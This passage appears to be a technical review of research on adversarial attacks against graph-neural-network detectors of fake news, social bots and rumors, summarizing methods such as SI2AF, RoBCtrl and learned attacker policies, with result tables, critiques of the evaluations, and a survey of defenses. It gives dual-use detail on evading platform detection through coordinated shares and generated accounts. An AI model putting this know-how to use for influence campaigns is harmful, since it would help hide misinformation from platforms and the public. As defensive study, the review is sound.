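The direct attack did better than the indirect attack only against GAT. But the comparison is probably unfair, because the direct attack used 25 accounts on Politifact and 250 on Gossipcop, while the indirect rates appear to come from the main experiment, which used 170 and 1,600. They appear to come from there because Wang and colleagues report that the direct attack improved the GAT results by 81.8% on Politifact and 147.6% on Gossipcop, which exactly match the increases from 0.33 to 0.60 and from 0.21 to 0.52.

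Indirect attacks can have an advantage when there are many targets. If an account has already shared four targeted fake stories, one new share of a real story changes that account's vector in all four neighborhoods, while a direct share adds the account to only one. This could matter here because the budget counts total shares.

The attacks labeled indirect may not have been indirect, however. An indirect attack by definition requires an account that has already shared the target post. Crowd workers have shared only real news, so they can't attack a fake post indirectly, yet the test of post popularity used only crowd workers. The formal list of actions also pairs controlled accounts with target posts, which would make every action a direct share of a target. The main results are therefore better evidence of what a few hundred coordinated shares can do than of whether direct or indirect attacks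 are stronger.

Popularity also protects posts less consistently against direct attacks. Among posts with at least 10 shares, the success rate reached 0.96 in one group against the GCN on Politifact and 1.0 in one group against GAT on Gossipcop. Twenty-five accounts should have little effect on a post with hundreds of sharers, so these groups may be very small or contain many posts the detector had already mislabeled.

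### SI2AF: choosing accounts and posts by community

The 2023 attack sorts accounts by how many posts they have shared, so it can't distinguish among the many users who have shared only one post. SI2AF, an attack Zeng and colleagues introduced in May 2025, also uses each account's position in the network.

SI2AF starts from structural entropy, which measures how many bits are needed to describe each step of a random walk along the edges. A good division into communities lowers this number because the walk mostly stays inside one community, where a short local address is enough. Suppose two users have shared the same two posts, two other users have shared two other posts, and one extra share connects the groups. Describing each step takes about 2.97 bits without communities and 2.09 when each group is treated as a community. SI2AF searches for a hierarchy of communities that minimizes the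 entropy, giving more weight to a share when the post resembles what the user usually posts.

The hierarchy then determines three things:

- **Account types:** SI2AF ranks all users by an influence score based on the entropy along their path through the hierarchy. With the Politifact budgets, it draws bots from the lowest 59% of users, cyborgs from the next 29% and crowd workers from the top 12%. Crowd workers no longer need a perfect record of sharing real news.
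- **Posts to share:** for each target, the attack considers only posts from the target's own community.
- **Which accounts act:** accounts that share smaller communities with the target are more likely to be used.

SI2AF combines three strategies: sharing the target itself (direct), sharing real news from the same community (indirect), and sharing other fake news from that community (feedback). The feedback strategy addresses the coarse reward in the 2023 method by letting the agents learn from the detector's labels for related fake posts before the target's label changes. Using all three together worked better on Gossipcop than using any one alone.

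Zeng and colleagues compared SI2AF with the 2023 method, using the same number of accounts of each type. The table shows success rates on fake news. BiGCN and GCAN are GNNs designed to detect misinformation.

| Detector | Politifact, 2023 method | Politifact, SI2AF | Gossipcop, 2023 method | Gossipcop, SI2AF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| GCN | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
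| GraphSAGE | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| BiGCN | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| GCAN | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

SI2AF beats the 2023 method in every row, by 6 to 32 points. On Politifact, its lead over the next-best attack is smaller, at 3 to 7 points, because other attacks did better there than the 2023 method. One of them was SGA, which works on a target's two-hop neighborhood and was not designed for social networks.

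In this rerun, the 2023 method's success rate fell from 0.92 to 0.21 against a GCN on Politifact and rose from 0.21 to 0.80 against GAT on Gossipcop. Zeng and colleagues' detectors had different accuracies (their Gossipcop GCN reached 93.8%, compared with 82.8% in 2023), and a case study shows the controlled accounts in the rerun sharing the target directly. Either could explain part of the change. The GCN was not the weakest detector in the rerun on either dataset, so its weakness in 2023 may have come from how Wang and colleagues trained it.

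The rerun also raises doubts about whether combining account types helps. On Politifact, bots alone matched or beat the full 2023 attack against all five detectors. Combining the types helped more on Gossipcop, where the rate against the GCN was 0.78 with all three types and at most 0.68 with only one.

Popularity gave posts less protection against SI2AF than against the 2023 method. Against GraphSAGE on Politifact, SI2AF's success rate was 0.44 for fake posts with fewer than 10 shares and 0.35 for those with at least 100, while the 2023 method's rate fell from 0.38 to 0.24. Both attacks had 170 accounts, compared with 10 in the earlier popularity test, so a well-funded campaign may be able to hide stories that have already spread.

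### Hardening the detectors

Wang and colleagues suggest defenses but don't test them. They advise watching accounts with good records as closely as suspected bots, and monitoring what a story's sharers do elsewhere, since an indirect attack adds no new links to the story itself.

Zeng and colleagues tested a defense in which they ran SI2AF, kept its fake shares in the graph, and trained the detectors further on that graph. They report that this reduced the attacks' effect on the predicted probabilities by 41.54% on average. The next table shows the average probability of being fake that the hardened detectors gave to fake Gossipcop posts.

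| Detector | No attack | 2023 method | SI2AF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 93.1% | 63.0% | 56.4% |
| GCN | 90.4% | 68.4% | 60.5% |
| GraphSAGE | 91.8% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| BiGCN | 83.9% | 61.4% | 53.7% |
| GCAN | 87.3% | 58.2% | 56.2% |

SI2AF still lowers the average by 30 to 37 points. Every average stays above 50%, but the detectors could still miss half of the fake posts. If half the posts scored 90% and the other half 20%, the average would be 55%. Zeng and colleagues don't report success rates against the hardened detectors, so we don't know how many posts the defense stops from escaping detection.

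The extra training also uses attacks on the target posts. If the final test used the same posts, the detectors had already been trained on their labels and on the kind of fake shares around them, much as in the transductive tests that Gosch and colleagues criticized. A platform would need the defense to work on stories that no one has labeled yet.

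## Adding new accounts to protect social bots: RoBCtrl

SI2AF and the 2023 attack on news posts only used accounts that already existed, but someone who runs bots can also open new ones. In *RoBCtrl*, from October 2025, Yang, Zeng and colleagues attack GNNs that label Twitter accounts as bots or humans, using a mix of existing and newly generated accounts. The targets are themselves accounts, and the attacker only adds to the graph:

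$$\max_{V_g,\,E_c} \sum_{v \in O} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_v \neq y_v] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |V_g| \le \Delta_v, \quad |E_c| \le \Delta_e$$

Here $V_g$ is the set of generated accounts and $E_c$ is the set of new links. Each set has its own budget. Every new link joins a controlled account to a target, so the attack is direct. The sum gives equal weight to humans labeled as bots and bots labeled as humans, although a bot operator gains only from the second error.

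### Limited control and almost unlimited sight

Yang, Zeng and colleagues criticize earlier attacks for assuming that the attacker can change any edge. They write that bot developers control few accounts and can't access the whole network. Their own attacker is limited in what it can edit, but it still has access to all posts, user metadata and friendships, and to the labels of some users.

The detector is a black box in a strict sense, because the attacker never queries it and instead trains a GCN as a surrogate. The experiments test the attack on six detectors: a separate GCN, SGC (a simplified GCN), GAT, GraphSAGE, AirGNN and APPNP. All six are general-purpose GNNs that were not designed for finding bots.

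### Generating accounts and choosing links

The attacker controls 200 accounts of three types. The 100 automated bots have sparse profiles and few connections, and the 50 cyborgs have fuller profiles and seek out connections. Both types come from the existing data. The other 50 are "evolving bots", new accounts that imitate real users.

A diffusion model called DiffBot produces the new accounts. It starts from a real user's features, a list of numbers $x_0$ that summarizes the user's metadata and text, and adds random noise $\epsilon$:

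$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{a}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{a}_t}\,\epsilon$$

As $t$ grows, $\bar{a}_t$ shrinks and less of the original remains. For example, if $\bar{a}_t = 0.81$, a feature of 2.0 with noise of −0.5 becomes about 1.58. A neural network trained to recover the original from the noisy version then removes the noise step by step, and might return 1.9. The result resembles the real user but is not an exact copy. It is a list of numbers, so a real attacker would still have to create a profile and posts to match.

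Each account type has its own agent. The agents propose links and share a reward, as in the 2023 attack on news posts.

The agents decide using the target's vector and a summary of the whole graph. The basic version of this summary is an average over all accounts, which loses most of the detail. An improved version divides the accounts into communities using structural entropy, the measure behind SI2AF, and gives the agents one vector per community. This lets the agents respond to changes in a community without tracking every account in it. The attack recalculates the communities periodically as the graph changes.

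In tests with 1,000 training steps, this grouping shortened the attack by an average of 5.5% on one dataset and 3.9% on another. The attack was also slightly stronger with grouping. On Cresci-15, a GCN's accuracy fell to 72.4% with grouping and 74.0% without it, but these figures varied by 4 to 5 points between runs, so the difference could be chance.

### Datasets and budgets

| | Cresci-15 | TwiBot-20 | MGTAB | MGTAB-Large |
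|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 5,301 | 229,580 | 10,199 | 410,199 |
| Links | 14,220 | 227,979 | 1,700,108 | 233,577 |
| Labeled bots | 3,351 | 6,589 | 2,748 | 2,748 |
| Labeled humans | 1,950 | 5,237 | 7,451 | 7,451 |
| New links, as a share of existing links | 15% | 4% | 0.35% | 4% |

On TwiBot-20, the budget is about 9,100 new links, or 46 per controlled account. *RoBCtrl* sets no penalty for adding these links and assumes that no target refuses one.

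### Detection before and after the attack

Each cell below gives a detector's accuracy with no attack, after the most damaging rival attack, and after RoBCtrl. The rival attacks include random links, a rule called DICE that cuts a target's links and adds others, and gradient attacks.

| Detector | Cresci-15 | TwiBot-20 | MGTAB | MGTAB-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 91.8 / 87.7 / 63.2 | 79.1 / 77.3 / 71.9 | 78.5 / 77.7 / 76.1 | 83.3 / 78.3 / 70.8 |
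| GAT | 92.0 / 87.9 / 48.2 | 85.5 / 84.1 / 54.1 | 73.0 / 72.4 / 72.2 | 83.4 / 77.6 / 72.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 95.1 / 89.0 / 56.6 | 85.4 / 83.8 / 84.0 | 85.7 / 83.7 / 83.4 | 86.5 / 84.1 / 84.6 |
| AirGNN | 94.4 / 90.1 / 45.2 | 72.7 / 68.2 / 55.3 | 72.4 / 72.3 / 72.2 | 81.9 / 76.9 / 72.1 |
| APPNP | 94.6 / 89.9 / 49.3 | 76.2 / 73.6 / 65.1 | 83.7 / 83.3 / 77.1 | 84.0 / 78.0 / 72.2 |
| SGC | 92.0 / 89.7 / 53.3 | 78.4 / 77.3 / 69.1 | 75.8 / 74.9 / 74.1 | 81.8 / 77.1 / 72.0 |

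RoBCtrl does more damage than every other attack in 22 of the 24 combinations. The exceptions are GraphSAGE on the two large graphs, where random links do slightly more damage. Yang, Zeng and colleagues attribute GraphSAGE's resistance on those graphs to its neighbor sampling, which tends to leave out a handful of fake links. None of the other attacks adds accounts, so the comparison doesn't show whether RoBCtrl is better than a simpler attack that does.

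We also can't tell from these figures how many bots escaped detection. On Cresci-15, the GCN ends at 63.2%, which is also the share of labeled accounts that are bots, so a detector that labeled every account a bot would score about the same. On TwiBot-20, GAT ends at 54.1%, close to that dataset's 55.7% share of bots. If these detectors did label every account a bot, the attack hid no bots and instead caused real users to be flagged. This is possible because the attack adds many links between bots and real users, which may make the real users look like bots.

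On MGTAB-Large, the attack may have had the opposite effect. Five of the six detectors end with accuracy between 70.8% and 72.2%, close to the 73.1% they would score by labeling every account human and so missing every bot. *RoBCtrl* reports only accuracy, so it's unclear which effect the attack had.

The attack appears to fail on MGTAB, which Yang, Zeng and colleagues attribute to the density of the graph. Accounts there have about 178 links on average, compared with fewer than two on Cresci-15, so a few fake links have little influence. But density is not the whole explanation. GAT and AirGNN were already no better than calling every account human before the attack, so they had little accuracy to lose. In the separate test of state grouping, GAT started at 84.4% accuracy on MGTAB, and the attack reduced it to 74.2% even without grouping.

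Yang, Zeng and colleagues also argue that the altered graphs keep their original statistics. Some statistics barely changed, but on Cresci-15 the largest connected group of accounts grew from 1,275 to 1,778, which a platform could notice.

### How much the new accounts add

The ablations compare automated bots alone, automated bots with cyborgs, and all three types, including the generated accounts. Averaged over all 24 combinations, the full attack lowered accuracy by about 16.4 points, of which adding the generated accounts to the other two types contributed only 1.5. In three combinations, adding them made the attack weaker. They made an unusually large difference against a GCN on Cresci-15, where accuracy fell to 74.0% with automated bots alone, 73.1% with automated bots and cyborgs, and 63.2% with all three types.

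Most of the damage comes from accounts that were already in the graph. Even the 1.5 points from the generated accounts may not be due to the diffusion model, because the full attack has 50 more accounts than the version without them. A fair test would replace the generated accounts with 50 more existing ones.

### Protecting a bot with one new account

*My Brother Helps Me* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier attack that adds only one new account and one link, which joins that account to the target bot or to one of the bot's neighbors. The attack has to make both the bot and the new account look human. It trains an R-GCN as a surrogate, uses it to design the new account, and then converts the design back into profile numbers that someone could set.

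Those numbers have limits. The new account has no followers, so the attacker doesn't have to buy any. It has at most 100 active days, compared with an average of 2,128 in the TwiBot-22 dataset. It has no profile description or posts that the detector can read, but its post count can be as high as 40,000. An account that reached both limits would have averaged 400 posts a day, which would be conspicuous.

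On Cresci-15, four detectors labeled about 95% of the target bots as human after the attack and almost never flagged the new accounts. On TwiBot-22, the attack's success rate ranged from 73.7% to 94.0%, and the detectors flagged between 2.7% and 12.9% of the new accounts.

The success rates on TwiBot-22 probably include many bots that the detectors would have missed without the attack. In an ablation, Wang, Nie and colleagues gave the new account the target bot's own features. A neighbor with the same features shouldn't make the bot look more human, but the success rate against an R-GCN was 74.9%, slightly above the 73.7% for the designed neighbor. The paper doesn't give the detectors' miss rate before the attack, which would confirm or rule out this explanation.

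### Is adding accounts more realistic than changing links?

*PEANUT*, from March 2026, argues that an attacker usually can't modify existing users or the relationships between them, but that anyone can create a fake account. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) similarly argues that an attacker may lack the access needed to change historical records, but doesn't need that access to add new ones.

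Lan and Yuan test an attacker who can add one new node and one link per target. The attacker queries the classifier for its scores and uses reinforcement learning to choose the new node's features. These are steered toward the average features of the class that the classifier ranks second for the target. The table shows how often a GCN mislabeled the targets in citation networks.

| New node | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
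|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 31.6% | 21.5% | 23.7% |
| Random | 23.7% | 37.0% | 22.8% | 62.8% |
| Best rival attack | 48.0% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 81.2% |
| Lan and Yuan | 63.8% | 74.0% | 58.9% | 88.8% |

A single well-designed neighbor can therefore do a lot of damage, though on PubMed adding any node, well designed or not, causes most of the increase.

*PEANUT* attacks the whole graph and needs only one query. It reads the classifier's scores for all nodes, finds the strongest pattern that the nodes share (the dominant eigenvector of a matrix that compares their scores), and links each new node to the existing nodes with weights that follow this pattern. On Cora, SGC's accuracy was 86.9% before the attack. Adding 1% more nodes lowered it by only 0.7 points, but adding 5% lowered it by 41.6 points and adding 10% by 58.7. Random weights did nearly as well, lowering accuracy by 33.3 points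 with 5% more nodes and by 56.4 with 10%.

Those weights undermine the claim that the attack is realistic. A new node can have weak links to half the graph or more, but no one can follow an account with a weight of 0.03. The attack works because the classifier accepts fractional links without checking them. A social platform that records each follow as a 0 or a 1 would not have this weakness.

Adding nodes can also look more powerful than it is because of how papers count edits. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, against a simplified GNN with no defense, the best attack that adds nodes can do at least as much damage as the best attack that changes the existing graph, with an equal or smaller budget. The proof replaces each added link between two nodes with a new node that connects to both. The attacker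 can give the new node features that reproduce the link's effect, then adjust them to do more harm. But this counts a new node with two links as one edit, the same as a single link. On a platform, opening an account and getting two connections could be far harder than adding one connection.

Adding new accounts is clearly more realistic than rewiring links between strangers. It has less of an advantage over using a purchased account to follow or repost someone, because that also leaves other people's links unchanged and the purchased account comes with a history. A new account is most useful for protecting the attacker's own bot, because the attacker controls both ends of the link and doesn't need a stranger to accept it.

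### Screening new accounts

Platforms can check accounts when they register and treat recent ones with suspicion. An attacker can choose a new account's name and whom it follows, but can't give it years of activity. DiffBot copies the features of established users, so if those features include account age or follower numbers, the attacker can't create the account that the simulation adds. *RoBCtrl* doesn't test its generated accounts against registration checks or report how often the detectors flag them.

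Breuer and colleagues report that fake accounts that passed Facebook's registration checks and formed connections made up roughly 5% of monthly active users in 2019. *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks* (2023) describes an "early detection paradox" in catching these accounts. Most detectors rely on an account's friendships and posts, which are what the platform wants to prevent. Checking the account's features again won't help much either, because the account has just passed such a check.

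A platform could give links from new accounts less weight until those accounts have a record of activity. This would weaken attacks that rely on new accounts, and the platform wouldn't have to decide which accounts are fake, but links from genuine new users would also count for less. It would do little against the 150 existing accounts in RoBCtrl.

### Filtering unreliable links: RABot

Another defense, used by the bot detector *RABot* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is to remove suspicious links before the GNN uses them. A small neural network gives each account a score between 0 and 1, and the similarity of two linked accounts is 1 minus the difference between their scores. RABot drops the link if the similarity is below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.5, and a reinforcement-learning policy adjusts it during training. RABot also creates artificial training examples of the rarer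 class.

RABot with an R-GCN inside it raised accuracy from 96.6% to 98.8% on Cresci-15, from 84.7% to 87.4% on TwiBot-20 and from 89.3% to 91.2% on MGTAB. Without the filter, it scored 86.0% on TwiBot-20 and 89.7% on MGTAB, so the filter accounts for about half of the gain on TwiBot-20 and most of it on MGTAB. The filter also did better than removing the same share of links at random.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed that RABot copes with the misleading links already in the data, but they did not test it against any attacker, let alone one who adapts to the filter. All three of their datasets also appear in *RoBCtrl*, so running that attack against RABot would be a natural next experiment.

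Results from other filters suggest that it matters whether an attack adapts to the filter. In *PEANUT*, a filter that removes links between nodes with dissimilar features almost stopped the attack on Cora, limiting the loss to 0.4 points with 5% more nodes, but it also lowered accuracy on the clean graph by about 3 points. That attack doesn't try to get past a filter, however. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that such filters also work well against ordinary node-adding attacks, because the most harmful features make a new node unlike its target. When they added a reward for making new nodes resemble their neighbors, the attack became effective again.

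RABot's filter compares predicted labels instead of raw features, so an attacker would have to adapt differently. Suppose a target bot scores 0.9 and a human-looking helper account scores 0.2. Their similarity is 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5 removes the link. If the bot scores 0.6, the similarity is 0.6 and the link stays. The filter would protect the detector better on obvious bots than on borderline ones, whose labels a single new neighbor is most likely to change.

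## Learning an attacker's policy from recorded attacks

RABot's filter scores links without using records of past attacks. A platform that has caught attackers before can also look up which links they added and in what order. Lyu and colleagues (2024) use such records to train a rumor detector. Their method, MoE-BiEntIRL, first learns a policy that imitates the recorded attackers. The policy gives each possible edit a probability that depends on the current graph. The method then uses the policy to generate new attacks and trains the detector on them.

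Lyu and colleagues give the example of three users who spread the same false story on X. The first bought followers and posted it, the second reposted it to a large following, and the third had almost no followers and posted a copy. In their experiments, however, all the recorded attacks come from algorithms rather than real attackers. The four algorithms are PR-BCD, AdRumor-RL, a version of GC-RWCS that adds links, and a simple rule that uses PageRank to link influential users and messages. They could only add links between users and messages the attacker controlled, so none of them bought followers. Lyu and colleagues kept the best one to three attacks from each algorithm, with five or 20 links per attack, so the policy learns from at most 60 recorded links per algorithm.

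### Why imitation can drift

The simplest way to copy an attacker is behavior cloning, which trains a classifier to predict the attacker's next edit from the current graph. But a mistake changes the graph for the next prediction. If the classifier links a rumor to the wrong user, its next prediction starts from a graph that is not in the recorded attacks, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

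*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations an expert encounters can make up to about $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. In one example, each prediction becomes the input for the next. With a 1% error rate, the paper's formula gives an average of 0.15 mistakes over five steps and 1.86 over 20, compared with 0.05 and 0.20 if mistakes didn't affect later steps.

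Lyu and colleagues say they avoid behavior cloning because of this drift, but more recent theory weakens their argument. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that cloning doesn't have to get worse as sequences get longer, provided that it uses a logarithmic loss, the total reward is on a fixed scale, and the class of models is not too complex and includes the expert's policy. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also describes drift as milder for discrete choices, such as which link to add, than for continuous control. Lyu and colleagues don't test behavior cloning, so we don't know how much drift would matter over five or 20 links.

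### Inferring a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain observed behavior. Lyu and colleagues use a linear reward, $\theta^\top f(s,a)$, where $f(s,a)$ lists the features of adding link $a$ to graph $s$ and $\theta$ contains the weights to learn. They take human-readable features from AdRumor-RL, such as a user's influence or a rumor's predicted probability.

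Many sets of weights can explain the same behavior. If all the weights are zero, for example, every action is equally good. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by choosing the most random distribution of behavior whose average features match the recorded ones. They used it to model the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their model assigns probabilities to whole routes, while Lyu and colleagues use a simpler version that scores one action at a time:

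$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top f(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\theta^\top f(s,a'))}$$

The sum runs over all the links the attacker could have added. Training increases the weight of a feature if the chosen link has more of it than the average link under the current model. Suppose each link has two features, the user's influence and the rumor's probability. The recorded attacker chose a link with features (0.9, 0.8) over two others with (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.1). With both weights at zero, each link has a probability of 1/3, and the average features are (0.53, 0.57). The chosen link is above average by 0.37 and 0.23, so a training step of size 1 adds those amounts to the weights. The chosen link's probability then rises from 33% to 40%.

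A social graph has too many possible links to sum over all of them, so Lyu and colleagues estimate the sum from 100 sampled alternatives for each recorded action. They favor alternatives that resemble the recorded link, but not too closely.

This version also ignores future rewards, so fitting the weights is the same calculation as training a linear classifier to pick out the recorded link. This step is therefore a kind of behavior cloning with a logarithmic loss. The method adds a second step, in which a reinforcement-learning program trains on the graph using the learned reward.

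Ziebart and colleagues show a drawback of scoring actions separately. Suppose three routes are equally good, but two of them begin with the same road. Their model gives each route a probability of 1/3, while the action-based model gives 1/4 to each of the two routes that share a road and 1/2 to the third. In an attack, the action-based model could similarly undervalue a first link that leaves many good options for the second link.

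### Several attackers at once

One set of weights may describe a group of attackers badly. If some prefer popular users and others avoid them, the average weight on popularity could be close to zero, which would describe neither group. Lyu and colleagues therefore use a mixture of experts, which combines several sets of weights:

$$p(a \mid s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k(s)\, p(a \mid s, \theta_k)$$

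Each "expert" $k$ is a model with its own weights $\theta_k$, and the gate $\alpha_k(s)$ determines how much that model counts for the current graph. A clustering algorithm estimates the number of models, which is usually below 10.

The recordings don't show which model should explain each link, so training alternates between two steps. The first step calculates each model's responsibility for each recorded link. If the gate weights two models equally, and they assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 to a link, their responsibilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The second step updates each model's parameters, giving more weight to links for which that model is more responsible. It also uses the responsibilities to train the gate.

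Two links can have almost the same features but very different effects on the detector, so the learned reward may guide the policy poorly. Lyu and colleagues compensate by replaying the recorded attacks. In every second one of the first 500 episodes, the program adds the recorded links and receives the highest reward seen so far. It also adjusts the reward weights to give those links a high score. The remaining 500 episodes use no replay, and the reported results are averages over the last 100. Copying recorded actions is therefore an important part of training, although the finished policy has to choose links by itself.

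### What the attack loss measures

In the general definition, the attacker tries to raise the attack loss. The experiments reverse the sign. They define the loss as

$$L_A = \sum_{v_i \in O} (g(v_i) - y_i)$$

where $g(v_i)$ is the predicted probability that target $v_i$ is a rumor. The targets are all rumors, so $y_i = 1$, and a successful attack makes $L_A$ more negative. Lyu and colleagues report the difference between its values before the attack and after $T$ added links:

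$$\Delta L_A = L_A(0) - L_A(T)$$

The true labels cancel out, which leaves the total fall in predicted rumor probability over the targets. A higher total means a stronger attack. If the predicted probabilities for three rumors change from 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.01, 0.90 and 0.55, the total is 0.98 + 0 + 0.05 = 1.03. A total of 1 can come from one rumor that drops from 1 to 0, or from ten rumors that drop from 0.99 to 0.89 and are still classified as rumors.

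The table shows this measure for attacks on a two-layer GCN. "Plain IRL" is maximum entropy IRL without the mixture or the replay.

| Dataset | Added links | Source of recordings | Recorded attacks | Plain IRL | MoE-BiEntIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 5 | PR-BCD | 4.865 | 4.650 | 4.989 |
| Weibo | 5 | AdRumor-RL | 4.877 | 4.770 | 4.990 |
| Weibo | 5 | PageRank | 3.000 | 5.000 | 4.860 |
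| Weibo | 20 | PR-BCD | 19.521 | 19.030 | 19.876 |
| Weibo | 20 | AdRumor-RL | 19.854 | 19.749 | 19.936 |
| Weibo | 20 | PageRank | 5.449 | 19.830 | 19.970 |
| Pheme | 5 | PR-BCD | 4.804 | 0.000 | 2.205 |
| Pheme | 5 | AdRumor-RL | 5.947 | 0.018 | 4.965 |
| Pheme | 5 | PageRank | 2.991 | 0.000 | 1.488 |

On Weibo, the learned policies and AdRumor-RL both lower the total by nearly one unit per link. Plain IRL lowers it almost as much, so the mixture and the replay add little there.

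The PageRank rows suggest that these policies do not closely copy the attacks they learned from. With 20 links, the recorded attacks scored 5.449 and the policy trained on them scored 19.970. A close copy would have scored about as low as the recorded attacks. The program seems to have found a strong attack of its own, perhaps because its features include the detector's rumor probabilities. High scores on Weibo therefore show that the policy attacks well, but they don't show that it has recovered the recorded attacker's strategy.

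Recovery is weaker on Pheme, where the learned policy achieves 46% of the original attack's effect for PR-BCD, 83% for AdRumor-RL and 50% for PageRank. Plain IRL fails almost completely, but apprenticeship learning, an older IRL method, reaches 1.788 from the PR-BCD recordings and 3.387 from the AdRumor-RL ones. We can't tell how much of MoE-BiEntIRL's improvement comes from the mixture of experts, because the ablation removes only the replay and the matching updates to the reward.

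### The same detector measured by accuracy

Five added links hardly change the undefended detector's accuracy on Weibo. It starts at 70.40% and falls by 0.40 percentage points under the PageRank attack, 0.44 under GC-RWCS and 0.20 under PR-BCD. The reported accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 1,017 messages, where one message accounts for 0.098 points, so the attacks cause about 4.1, 4.5 and 2.0 additional mistakes respectively.

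Accuracy falls so little because the attacker adds only 0.03% as many links as the graph already has, so the small drop doesn't show that the detector is robust. Five links can directly touch at most five messages, and the attacks cause between 0.4 and 0.9 mistakes per link. For a platform, accuracy over all messages is a poor measure of this kind of attack, because a spreader may care about only four or five rumors, and hiding them all would barely change accuracy.

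The two sets of results also come from different parts of the data. Lyu and colleagues learned the policies on the training split, where the attacker controls 20% of the authors and their messages. They measured the defenses on the test split, where the attacker controls every node. The test attacker has far more links to choose from. But the detector probably misses many test rumors even without an attack, and lowering the scores of those rumors doesn't affect accuracy. So we can't use the training results to estimate how many mistakes the detector would make on new messages.

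### What the defenses save

Lyu and colleagues train the defended detectors on two losses:

$$L_D = \sum_i L(y_i, y'_i) + \beta \sum_i L(y_i, \tilde{y}'_i)$$

Here $y'_i$ is the prediction on the clean graph and $\tilde{y}'_i$ is the prediction on the attacked graph. With $\beta = 8$, the attacked graph counts eight times as much as the clean one. In data augmentation, the attack policy stays fixed while the detector trains on its output. In adversarial training, the policy and the detector are trained alternately, as in Yang and colleagues' game.

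The table converts the main results into numbers of messages. The last three columns show how many more mistakes the detector makes under each attack, and a negative number means it makes fewer.

| Training | Correct without attack | PageRank | GC-RWCS | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 716 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| All recorded attacks | 720 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Augmentation, new PR-BCD attacks | 716 | 1.1 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
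| Augmentation, learned policy | 719 | 1.1 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Adversarial training, PageRank | 723 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, learned policy | 733 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

Augmentation with the learned policy saves three messages under each attack, which is 73% of the small loss under PageRank. Augmentation with new PR-BCD attacks also saves three, so a platform could have used that published algorithm instead, without recorded attacks or IRL. The learned policy's only advantage in this comparison is three more correct labels on the clean graph.

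After adversarial training with the learned policy, the attack causes the detector to mislabel between 1.3 and two fewer messages. The training improves accuracy without an attack by more, from 70.40% to 72.07%, or 17 messages. Under attack, this detector labels 18 or 19 more messages correctly than the undefended one, but most of that lead existed before the attack. Yang and colleagues found a similar side effect when they trained against simulated disguises.

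Even the gain of 17 messages may not be reliable. At 70% accuracy on 1,017 messages, the standard error is about 1.4 points, although the comparison is more precise than that because both detectors were tested on the same messages. Retraining the same detector could also change its accuracy by a point or more. Lyu and colleagues report no error bars because they thought these would take too much computation. They also report no defense results for Pheme or for attacks with 20 links, where a real difference would be easier to see.

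### What feature weights tell a defender

Like AdRumor-RL's formula, the learned reward is linear, so a platform can read its weights. For five-link attacks on Weibo, Lyu and colleagues compare the top eight features of AdRumor-RL with those of the learned reward. The two lists share four features for the subgraph that contains the target rumor. For the subgraph at the other end of the link, the shared features are AdRumor-RL's six influence features. A platform might therefore look more closely at unusual reposts by influential accounts.

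This test was easy because AdRumor-RL and the learned policy use the same features and the same learning algorithm. A platform wouldn't know which features a real attacker considers, and the attacker may not even have access to some of those the learned policy uses, such as the detector's exact probabilities. A high weight on one of these could help predict the attacker's choices without explaining them.

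*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyzes two reasons why inferred rewards can mislead. Several rewards usually fit the same behavior, and the assumed model of how rewards produce behavior may be wrong. AdRumor-RL's overlapping influence features illustrate the first problem. If a subgraph has only one user, the minimum, average and maximum influence are equal, so weights of 3, 0 and 0 on them give the same score as weights of 1, 1 and 1.

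Preference weights learned from recorded attacks can reflect what an attack required rather than what the attacker wanted. In *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shinde and Doshi (2025) inferred attackers' preferences from the system logs of six simulated computer intrusions. In all six, the highest-weighted group included "attributability" and "discoverability", even though attackers have reason to avoid being identified. These features stand for contacting a control server and downloading tools, which the attackers presumably did because the attack required it.

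Shinde and Doshi checked their results by comparing two IRL methods, whose feature rankings had correlations between 0.77 and 0.94. This agreement makes it less likely that the rankings are an accident of one algorithm, but both methods used the same features and recordings, so both could still be wrong about the attacker. Shinde and Doshi argue that an attacker's preferences last longer than particular tools, which would make them useful for recognizing a returning attacker, but six attacks are too few to establish that.

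A platform's records are also biased because they contain only the attackers it caught. If the platform is good at spotting reposts by popular accounts, its records will be full of them, and the learned reward will put a high weight on popularity even if the attackers who escaped used obscure accounts. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a platform may also mistakenly record ordinary behavior as an attack. They reduced the variation in their own recordings by grouping the algorithms by cost, which they expect to be harder with real attackers.

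### Attackers missing from the recordings

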